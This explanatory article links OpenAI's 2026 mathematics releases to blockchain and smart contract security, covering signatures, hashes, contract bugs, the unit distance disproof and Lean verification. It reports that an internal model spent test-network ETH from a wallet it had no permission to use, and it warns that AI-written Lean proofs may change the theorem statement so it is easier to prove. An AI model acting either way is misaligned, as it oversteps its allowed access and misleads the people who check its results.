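# AI Mathematics and Smart Contract Security After OpenAI's October 2026 Results

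## What smart contracts and blockchain protocols rely on

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of new results on open problems in mathematics, produced by a model it had not yet made public. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026), does not mention blockchains or smart contracts, but within a week people in the cryptocurrency business were arguing about whether to move their holdings. According to *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026), they were worried that a system that can settle problems which defeated mathematicians for decades might also find a flaw in the algorithms that protect digital money, although OpenAI had published no method of attack.

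A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Its protocol is the set of rules by which those computers agree on a single version of the record without a bank or other central bookkeeper. Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain in wide use, records little more than who has paid whom. Ethereum also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold assets and move them according to their code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026), which is separate from the October mathematics, put the value that smart contracts routinely secure at more than $100 billion.

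Mathematics protects this money in several places, and a discovery that endangers one may not affect the others. Following a single payment is the easiest way to see these places.

### From a wallet to a contract's balance

Suppose Bob wants to pay 1.2 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, into a contract. The example and its figures come from *Blocks*, a page in ethereum.org's developer documentation.

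Bob's ether exists as entries in the shared record, and his wallet is only an application. Bob holds a private key, a secret number that lets him spend the ether. According to *Ethereum accounts*, another ethereum.org page, software normally picks this number at random and writes it as 64 hexadecimal characters, which leaves roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The software computes a public key from the private key, and Bob can show the public key to anyone. It then computes his address, the account number that other people pay into, by applying a hash function to the public key. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to work back from the string to the data or how to find two pieces of data with the same string. Ethereum uses Keccak-256, and Bob's address is the last 20 bytes of its output.

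When Bob pays, his wallet creates a transaction. According to *Transactions*, also from ethereum.org, it contains the recipient, the amount, the most Bob will pay in fees, and a counter (the nonce) that rises by one each time so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. Because the recipient here is a contract, the transaction also has a data field, whose first four bytes identify which of the contract's functions to run. The wallet then signs the transaction with Bob's private key. Anyone can check that the signature matches Bob's account, and the private key never crosses the network, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Cryptography* points out.

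A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved these exact bytes, but not that they understood them. The data field is a string of hexadecimal characters that few people can read, and developers call the habit of approving it anyway "blind signing". Some wallets now translate the field into plain language before the user approves it.

The signed transaction goes out to the network and waits in a pool with others. Every twelve seconds the protocol picks one validator at random. A validator is a computer whose operator has deposited 32 ETH as collateral and can lose some or all of it for provable dishonesty. The chosen validator takes transactions from the pool, orders them, runs them, and packs them into a block with a hash of the previous block. Each transaction must first pass checks described in O'Reilly's guide to Ethereum: the signature must be valid, the counter must match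 the account's own, and the sender must have enough ether. Bob starts with only 0.5 ETH, but his transaction passes because the same block has already applied a payment of 1 ETH to him from Alice.

Now the contract's code runs, on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simulated computer that behaves identically on every machine in the network. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* gives its definition as a mathematical function:

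Y(S, T) = S′

Here S is the old state, which consists of every account's balance and every contract's code and stored data. T is a set of valid transactions, and S′ is the new state. The same S and T always give the same S′. If the code accepts Bob's payment, the contract's balance goes from 0 to 1.2 ETH, and Bob has 0.295 ETH left after a fee of 0.005 ETH. If the code rejects the call, Bob gets his 1.2 ETH back but still pays a fee of 0.0035 ETH for the computation, and the failed transaction stays in the block.

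Other validators then rerun the same transactions and compare their result with the block's. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old payment would change every later hash, and everyone running the software would notice. After a while the block becomes final, and undoing it would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars.

Bob's key mattered only until the contract began to run. The contract has no private key, and its code alone determines who may withdraw the 1.2 ETH.

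### Conjectures, proofs and hardness assumptions

The argument over the October results depends on a few mathematical terms. A conjecture is a general statement that someone believes but no one has yet proved. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives the prime numbers 41, 43 and 47 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and it continues to give primes up to n = 39. Someone who checked only those values might well conjecture that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n.

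A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. Here, n = 40 is a counterexample because the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because they can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1). Checking examples could not establish this, no matter how many were checked. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, and most of the rest are general proofs.

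A hardness assumption is a belief that no efficient method solves a given problem. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 takes a few seconds by hand. Finding the two prime factors of 10,403 takes longer, and when the primes have hundreds of digits, no published method can find them in a useful amount of time on an ordinary computer. RSA, an older scheme for encryption and signatures, depends on this difficulty. But nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist. The evidence is that many able people have looked for one and failed, so a new way of searching that can run continuously worries cryptographers even before it finds anything.

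Such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that in late October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long used this hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The disproof does not give anyone a way to forge Bob's signature, which depends on a different problem. Even when a disproved assumption does bear on a working system, the faster method that disproves it may still be far too slow at the sizes people use.

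### Signatures and hashes

Bitcoin and Ethereum both authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. An elliptic curve here is a very large but finite set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The private key is a number of nearly eighty digits, and the public key is the point you get by adding one standard point to itself that many times. Repeated doubling makes this quick, but everyone assumes that recovering the private key from the public key is hard. The statement in *Ethereum accounts* that "you cannot derive a private key from public keys" is therefore a hardness assumption, though a well-tested one.

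If somebody could in practice compute Bob's private key from his public key, they could sign a payment in his name. The network would process that payment like any other. There would be no bug to find, and nothing in the record would distinguish the theft from Bob's own spending. If a hash function were broken, two different transactions or blocks could have the same hash, and the chain of hashes would no longer expose tampering.

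A faulty implementation can allow the same theft even when the mathematics is sound. For example, a wallet program with a poor source of randomness might generate only a few billion different keys, and a thief could try them all. The wallet's maker can fix the program, and users can move their money to new keys.

A false assumption takes much more work to fix, because the scheme is part of the protocol. Developers have to write new rules, the people who run the network's computers have to adopt them, and holders may have to move their funds to a new kind of key. Ethereum's developers have begun planning for this. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) describes a proposed upgrade that would replace the elliptic-curve signatures on transactions, the related signatures that validators use, and a third algebraic component with constructions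 built on hash functions. Drake, who works at the Ethereum Foundation, considers algebraic schemes especially exposed to AI. Danga's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026) reported in November that the foundation's researchers had chosen a hash for the upgrade that builds on one Ethereum already uses. This narrows what the network has to trust, but the security of a practical hash function is also an assumption.

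### Proof systems

Having every validator repeat every computation is safe but slow. Some protocols let one party run a large batch of transactions elsewhere and submit a short proof that the outcome is correct, so validators only have to check the proof. Others use zero-knowledge proofs for privacy. These show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as that a payer has enough money without disclosing how much.

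Such a system must be sound, meaning that it must not accept false statements. Soundness can fail because an underlying assumption is false, and many of these systems use their own elliptic curves. It can also fail because of an implementation error. The programmer has to specify each condition that the proof must cover, and if one is missing, the checker may accept a valid proof of a weaker statement than intended. In either case, validators have little chance of catching the error because they no longer redo the calculations. Someone could use a false proof to create coins from nothing, and if the protocol hides amounts, the extra coins might go unnoticed for a long time.

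Who can fix this depends on where the checker is. If it is part of the protocol, the network has to adopt a rule change. Often the checker is itself a smart contract, and then whoever controls that contract, if anyone does, has to fix it.

### The contract's own arithmetic and logic

*Smart contract security*, from the same ethereum.org documentation, includes an example contract for a vending machine that sells items at 2 ether each. It rejects a purchase if the number of items exceeds the payment divided by 2 ether. The EVM divides whole numbers and drops the remainder, so a buyer who sends 3 ether can get only one item, and the contract keeps the extra ether unless other code returns it. This rounding favors the seller, but a contract that holds a large pool of money and lets users trade as often as they like may pay out more than it should if it rounds in their favor. OpenZeppelin (2026),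 a firm that carries out audits (reviews of a contract's code by security specialists), listed a loss of rounding precision at the exchange Balancer among its cases from 2025.

The toy contract's second function pays out everything in the machine, and one line in it rejects any caller but the owner. Without that line, anyone could empty the machine with a properly signed, valid transaction. The flaw would be in the contract's code, which would allow something its programmers did not intend, even though no hardness assumption had failed and the EVM had worked as designed.

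Most of the famous losses look like this. In 2016 the DAO, an investment fund in the form of a contract, lost 3.6 million ETH because its code sent money out before updating its record of balances, which let the recipient withdraw again before the update. Flaws in a wallet contract from the company Parity led to a $30 million theft and, in a separate incident, permanently locked over $300 million in ether. OpenZeppelin's list also includes a case with no attacker, in which Paxos, which issues dollar-backed tokens, accidentally minted $300 trillion of them.

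New theorems about primes or geometry would not have exposed any of these flaws. If the October results matter for contract code, it is probably because a model that can sustain a long mathematical argument can also reason at length about what a program allows and whether its invariants hold. Invariants are conditions that must stay true whatever users do, such as a cap on the number of tokens.

### Who can repair a contract

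A developer who knows how to fix a faulty contract may still be unable to apply the fix, because nobody can rewrite the code at a contract's address. *Upgrading smart contracts*, also from ethereum.org, describes one workaround, called migration, in which developers publish a corrected contract, copy the balances to it, update every other contract that pointed to the old one, and persuade users to switch. Migration is slow, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in a single transaction before it is finished.

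Developers who plan ahead can use a proxy instead. Users call the proxy, a permanent contract that holds the data and passes each call to a second contract, which holds the logic. To upgrade, the developers publish a new logic contract and change the address stored in the proxy. OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* does not specify who has this power. It may be a single account, a wallet that needs several signatures (three out of five, say), or an organisation whose members vote. Some contracts also have an emergency stop that lets an authorised account block the vulnerable functions while the developers work on a repair.

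An administrator who can fix a contract's code can also replace it with harmful code, as can anyone who steals the administrator's key. An upgradeable contract's security therefore depends on the hardness assumption behind its administrators' signatures, however carefully they wrote the code. Many projects add a timelock, a mandatory delay before a change takes effect, so that users who object can withdraw first, but this also delays urgent patches.

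Repairing the code does not bring back the money, either. A bank can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer, and this difference led Roberts to think cryptocurrencies were a likely first target. Schneier, in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts a dumb idea because he considers a human process to be a security feature. Ethereum did once use such a process to reverse a theft. After the DAO theft, its developers proposed a hard fork, a change of rules that would return the stolen ether, and the community voted for it. According to AdGuard's *Smart contract vulnerabilities*, the change left two separate blockchains: Ethereum, which included the reversal, and Ethereum Classic, which kept the original record, including the theft.

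## What OpenAI published in October 2026

OpenAI published mathematical results in October 2026, and journalists, cryptographers and people in the cryptocurrency business connected them with digital money. Some accounts credit OpenAI itself with finding that AI can reach unexpected mathematical solutions that may matter for the security of blockchain protocols and smart contracts. No OpenAI text making that claim about the October results has been found.

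### Where the smart contract claim comes from

The closest match in wording dates from 20 May, more than four months before the October release. In *OpenAI's Breakthrough in Discrete Geometry and Its Implications for Cryptocurrency*, Miller (2026) wrote that OpenAI's AI had overturned a well-known conjecture and that the new solutions had "implications for cryptocurrency and smart contracts." This covers most of the later claim but does not mention security. Nobody has shown that the later accounts are based on it, but the earlier result and the October release are easy to confuse because the release also contains results on the same geometry problem.

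That problem is the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The goal is to arrange a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, because the diagonals are too long. If you slant the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles, the shorter diagonal is also one unit long, and you get five pairs.

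Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. More exactly, for every ε > 0, any n points have fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

Bob's payment does not depend on this theorem about distances. His signature uses points on a curve, but the software adds those points without measuring the distances between them, and the contract's code works with whole numbers. A model that is good at finding counterexamples might also be good at finding exploits, because a counterexample breaks a general statement much as an exploit breaks an invariant that a contract's programmers believed in. But that is a guess, and the theorem is weak evidence for it.

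In October the press made a different link, through cryptography. Roberts quoted a cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who warned, "We might lose public key cryptography." Public key cryptography includes the signatures on blockchain payments. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were also worried, mainly about where AI's continued progress in mathematics might lead.

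Roberts also corrected a rumor that the release would bring forward "Q-day", the day when quantum computers can break widely used encryption. The danger to blockchains that Roberts describes comes from a possible flaw in the signature algorithm, not from faulty contract code.

OpenAI has written about smart contracts elsewhere. In February, for example, it announced EVMbench, which tests how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in these contracts.

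### The 6 October release

OpenAI put the October results on GitHub, a site where programmers publish files and track changes to them. Leech and colleagues counted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The manuscripts outnumber the problems because the model often wrote several papers on one subject. The release groups these papers into a family.

According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, one such family contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is a central statement about which problems stay hard even when an approximate answer will do. A companion paper covers Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. It proves that, for any fixed factor below two, finding such a set at most that many times the size of the smallest is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose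 solutions a computer can check quickly.

This sort of result is evidence against a fast method, so it does not help an attacker. It does not give cryptographers a new basis for secure signatures either, because NP-hardness only requires that some networks be hard to solve, while a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). The results cover 90 of the 500 most important problems in mathematics, according to one AI-generated ranking, and Leech and colleagues put at least three at the level of a Fields Medal. Lean certificates, which let a computer check every step of a proof, cover 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

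OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published a result for roughly one in eleven. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. The lower rate is still remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but most attempts produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish.

According to OpenAI, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that works longer on each question. Leech and colleagues converted this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and a price of $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same as the successful ones, which OpenAI has not said, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. With such a model, both a criminal group and the people defending a signature scheme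 could afford to try many approaches to it.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. Leech and colleagues contrasted this with earlier work that used swarms of 10,000 agents.

According to OpenAI's notes, the best-known number theory result in the release fell outside the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The 199-page paper is about the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the plane where the horizontal coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on the center line, at 1/2. The paper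 proves that none lies to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lies to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver.

The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the estimate is off by at most about 10⁷⁰.

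Knowing how many primes there are in a range does not help break an RSA key, because it does not show which two primes were multiplied to make the key. Leech and colleagues put the result's practical value at "none". It does remove chance from some algorithms, including a well-known test of whether a number is prime, but the versions that use chance are already fast.

OpenAI took advice on the release from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quoted these advisers as calling the papers "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has said it will pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work through the main results.

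### What OpenAI held back

The most important omission from the release was the model itself, which OpenAI described as an internal frontier model. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore test the model on a signature scheme or a contract in October, and people who argued about the danger to blockchains had to infer its abilities from its finished papers.

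Those papers show little of how the model worked. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and the same ten came with a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's repository files these summaries under "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues rejected because the documents only summarize the attempts. For the other 362 results, a mathematician can check the argument but cannot see what the model tried first or how many ideas it dropped.

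The model's failures would also be informative, but OpenAI's announcement gives statistics on how many problems the model attempted and does not list them. It is therefore unclear whether the model ever tried one of the problems that blockchain signatures depend on. A serious attempt that failed would be mildly reassuring, while OpenAI would have good reason to publish nothing about one that succeeded. There is no public evidence of either, and the lack of information in the announcement should not be read as a hint.

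### Results that sound close to cryptography

*OpenAI Math Collection*, on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 103 of the 372 families: 40 in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), and 26 from neighboring fields such as logic, quantum computing and probability. No title mentions blockchains, cryptography, digital signatures, hash functions or zero-knowledge proofs. This is a partial check because it leaves out the other 269 families, though you would expect most results that might affect a blockchain to be in theoretical computer science.

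"Deterministic polynomial factorization over prime fields" is about factoring polynomials, whereas RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring whole numbers. The paper's title is one of several that could still alarm a reader who knows a little cryptography. Arithmetic in a prime field keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. If the prime is 5, x² + 1 factors into (x + 2)(x + 3), because the product is x² + 5x + 6, and 5 and 6 leave remainders of 0 and 1. Computers have factored polynomials like this quickly for decades by making random choices. The new method is deterministic, which means it doesn't need random choices.

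"Exact quantum factoring over a fixed finite gate set" concerns whole numbers, but its method needs a quantum computer. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor large numbers with a high probability of success. An exact procedure removes the remaining chance of failure, but engineers would still have to build a large enough machine.

The collection also lists a faster method for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. For example, you can make 19 from the list 3, 5, 8 and 14 by adding 5 and 14. Some of the first public-key schemes, in the 1970s, used a version of this problem, and cryptographers broke the best known of them in the 1980s. Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures do not use Subset Sum.

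The improvement is a theoretical advance that is still far from a practical attack. A classic method from 1974 takes about 2^(0.5n) steps for a list of n numbers, and the new one takes about 2^(0.49n). For 256 numbers, the count falls from 2^128 to about 2^125.4, which makes the new method roughly six times faster if each step takes the same time. A machine that did a billion billion steps per second would still need almost two trillion years to run it.

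Two titles touch on proof systems. One, "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", refers to probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written so that a checker can catch an error by reading only a few randomly chosen places. The short proofs that some blockchains use grew partly out of this idea. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium in a game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A theorem of this kind helps explain why even approximate equilibria are hard to find. It does not describe a proof system that a blockchain runs, and it would not help anyone forge a proof.

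The second is a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that many proof systems perform on large tables of numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) jokingly wrote its running time as n multiplied by log n to the power 0.9999999999999. Taken at face value, that exponent would save less than one part in a billion on a table with a billion entries. Even a large saving would only make honest proofs faster to produce.

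"A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion" is also about elliptic curves, but it is outside the collection. Leech and colleagues mention it because another proof in the release depends on it. That proof is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The curves in the manuscript may have infinitely many points whose coordinates are fractions, whereas a signature scheme uses a finite set of points whose coordinates are remainders. The two subjects share a good deal of theory, so a cryptographer might reasonably read the manuscript, but nothing in its title indicates a method for recovering keys.

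The result most clearly connected to a working cipher may be one on the Thorp shuffle. In this shuffle, you cut a deck into two equal halves and repeatedly drop the next card from each half, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. Cryptographers have used this shuffle to scramble short pieces of data, such as payment card numbers, into others of the same length. The October paper's title claims the best possible bound on how soon the deck becomes well mixed, and a proof of fast mixing would support the cipher's security.

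The collection also has hardly any coding theory, the study of how to add redundancy to a message so that it survives errors. The closest titles are about reconstructing a string from damaged copies and about Barker sequences, patterns of +1s and −1s that engineers use in radar.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. That would include uses in blockchains, and the papers' titles don't suggest any. He did not think this made the results unimportant. He expected that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, they would do many new things with them, some practical. These could include a cryptographic use, but that would be a further discovery.

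### Other publications that are easy to confuse with it

OpenAI linked its mathematics to cryptography two months earlier, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August. The company's description of that paper lists cryptography and coding theory among the fields in which it made advances. The August release was much smaller, with ten results, and also came with a document on the model's reasoning. A reader who attributes August's subjects to October's larger set of papers could easily believe that OpenAI had published hundreds of results relevant to cryptography.

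In mid-October OpenAI disclosed an incident that did involve a smart contract. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* that an internal research model needed to put a contract on an Ethereum test network, a practice version of the blockchain whose ether has no real value. The model paid for this from somebody else's test wallet, which it had no permission to use. The incident raised the question of what an AI agent will do with a wallet it can access, which would matter even if every signature scheme and contract were perfect. It revealed no flaw in any contract and was unrelated to the mathematical results.

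On 26 October, OpenAI released another group of results, this time including physics. Moon's report on the release led with the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous hardness assumption. The 6 October release had proved a famous conjecture about hardness, the Unique Games Conjecture. An account of OpenAI overturning a famous hardness assumption in October is therefore probably about the later release.

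On 8 December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic discover cryptographic flaw with AI* reported that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer. The US National Security Agency responded by recommending an immediate move to post-quantum standards, which are encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. If the report is accurate, the weakness concerns Bitcoin and Ethereum far more directly than anything in the October papers. But the report is a single secondary account, and the companies are restricting access to the results, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the weakness affects the curves and key sizes that blockchains use.

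## How a model reaches a result mathematicians did not expect, and how it is checked

A mathematical result can surprise specialists by contradicting what nearly everyone believed, or by confirming it through a route nobody had tried. Most mathematicians expected the October theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to be true, since it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis (RH), but they did not expect it to be proved separately. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

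The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was unexpected in both ways and is unusually well documented. OpenAI published the proof with an abridged version of the model's reasoning. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof and nine personal comments on why people had missed the disproof.

### Why square grids seemed the best

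The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbors and each pair uses two points.

Erdős did better in 1946 by rescaling the grid. In a large grid of n points with whole-number coordinates, nearly every point has 12 neighbors at distance 5. Four of them are 5 steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts all 12 neighbors at distance 1, which makes about 6n pairs, since each pair is shared by two points.

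Longer distances can give each point even more neighbors. If the squared distance is 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105, each point has 32. Multiplying the squared distance by a new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbors, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be much bigger before most points have all their neighbors inside it. The best compromise gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, C/log log n shrinks towards zero.

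Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, and that the upper bound was n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

There were decent reasons to believe Erdős. Nobody had substantially improved on the grid in almost eighty years, and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős's bound would also imply a related conjecture about how many different distances a set of points must have, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since proved that conjecture almost completely. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist and one of the nine commentators, took this as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too, although a false conjecture can also have true consequences.

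The proved upper limit was always much higher than the conjectured one. Since 1984 it has been a constant times n^(4/3), which did not rule out an arrangement well above the conjectured limit.

### What the new construction achieves

You can write the grid point (a, b) as a single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers. The number 5 is not prime among them, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the earlier step of 3 across and 4 up, shrunk to length one. Each prime that splits in this way gives new steps of length one, and Erdős got more steps by using more primes.

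The model kept the primes fixed and replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, such as ones that also contain √5 and √13. The size of a system is its degree, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers that Erdős used. In a suitable system of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers an independent choice, so the number of unit steps can grow exponentially with f. The points form a lattice, a regular grid, in 2f dimensions. The construction projects a bounded piece of that lattice onto the plane so that no two points land on the same spot.

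This works only if two problems stay small enough. Some combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the system, so they give no step. The lattice may also be so sparse that too few points fit into the piece. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which number theorists knew well, provides an infinite tower of systems in which both problems grow slowly enough.

The set has n points, where n is at most A^f, and at least about B^f pairs of points one unit apart. A and B are fixed numbers, and B is larger than A, so the number of such pairs is at least about n^(log B / log A). If A were 10 and B were 11, the exponent would be about 1.041 for every f, whereas in Erdős's grid the exponent approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

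The proven excess is far smaller than in this made-up example. OpenAI's proof gave no value for it, and the shorter proof gave about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that excess, doubling the guaranteed number of neighbors per point requires multiplying the number of points by a number with about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the excess to just over 0.014 by sharpening every step. With this larger excess, multiplying the number of points by 10⁵⁰ guarantees only about five times as many neighbors per point. The true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3.

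### Why people missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks a mathematician would have needed an unlikely combination of circumstances to succeed. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős insisted was true, be willing to explore other number systems, and know the theory of infinite towers well enough to see that it already contained what they needed.

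Sawin, also one of the nine commentators, explained why the third of these was so hard. If you replace the Gaussian integers with any other fixed system, you get Erdős's bound again. The choice of system therefore doesn't seem to matter, and you would see no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a frightening step that often fails.

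Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so.

Gowers suggested a way to measure how unexpected a proof is. If an expert given a hint of k bits needs time t to reconstruct the proof, its difficulty is the smallest possible value of roughly 2^k + t. The 2^k term is included because an expert with no hint could try every hint of that length. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, but Gowers argued that it should count for more when experts are confident that no counterexample exists. On the usual scale, learning something you had given a 1 in 32 chance is worth five bits. He guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly short hints, and that the proof by Guth and Katz would have needed much longer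 ones.

That made him tentatively suspect that models might have a special advantage in finding counterexamples and unlikely connections. The October results only partly fit this. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, so most of the release must have come from something other than a search for counterexamples. But a general proof can also depend on a connection between known ideas. The zeta function paper, for example, describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

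The episode also affects how much confidence to place in a hardness assumption that has survived for decades, as the unit distance conjecture had. Cryptographers have better evidence for their assumptions because they try to break their own schemes, while most of the effort on the conjecture had probably gone into proving it. But their failed attempts would still be weak evidence that a scheme can withstand a method combining two fields whose specialists rarely talk to each other.

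### From the prompt to a written proof

In May OpenAI (2026) described the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a separate program for searching through proof strategies. Staff tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems as part of a test of whether such models could contribute to research. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen used the model to find the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked that it was correct.

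The number theorist Arul Shankar read the record of the model's reasoning. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the one that succeeded. In one passage, it wrote that the best arrangements might require numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples". The record is useful evidence about the search, but Gowers cautioned that each recorded step might have involved a good deal of additional thought.

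The model produced the mathematics in one shot, according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the writing. The outside mathematicians also simplified the argument. For example, the model had balanced a large number of primes against the drawbacks of the number system, and Sawin noticed that one prime was enough.

A system built on another company's model has since reached much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum (2026)* describes a program that runs many AI agents on one problem and carries partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the program produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds, with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that the conjecture was false and that the attempt was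 worth the computing time.

For the ten August results, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the arguments into formal proofs in Lean, according to the OpenAI account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The October process is less clear. OpenAI's statement about a single prompt to a single agent, also reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), does not cover what the agent did next. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model wrote each full proof before checking it in Lean or went back and forth between writing and checking. He argued that if the model relied on Lean for feedback, its skill might not carry over to subjects where a computer cannot check the answer. That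 would be limited comfort for smart contract owners, because an attacker can test an exploit by running it on a private copy of the blockchain.

### What a Lean certificate guarantees

To certify a result, someone first translates its statement into Lean, usually using definitions from a large shared library called Mathlib. A person or a model then writes the proof in the same language. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, whereas a referee may lose concentration late in a long paper.

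A Lean file that compiles may still contain an unfinished proof. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step so that they can work on a long argument in pieces, and the file then compiles with a warning. They can also add their own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A complete certificate has no missing steps and uses only the standard axioms. Both conditions are easy to check with one command, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

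A proof file may also contain a slightly different theorem from the one given in its title. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warned newcomers to Lean against trusting an AI-written proof merely because it compiles. The recommended safeguard is to keep the theorem statements in a separate directory and check the finished proofs against them with two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator. If a model has changed a statement to make it easier to prove, the comparison should reveal the change.

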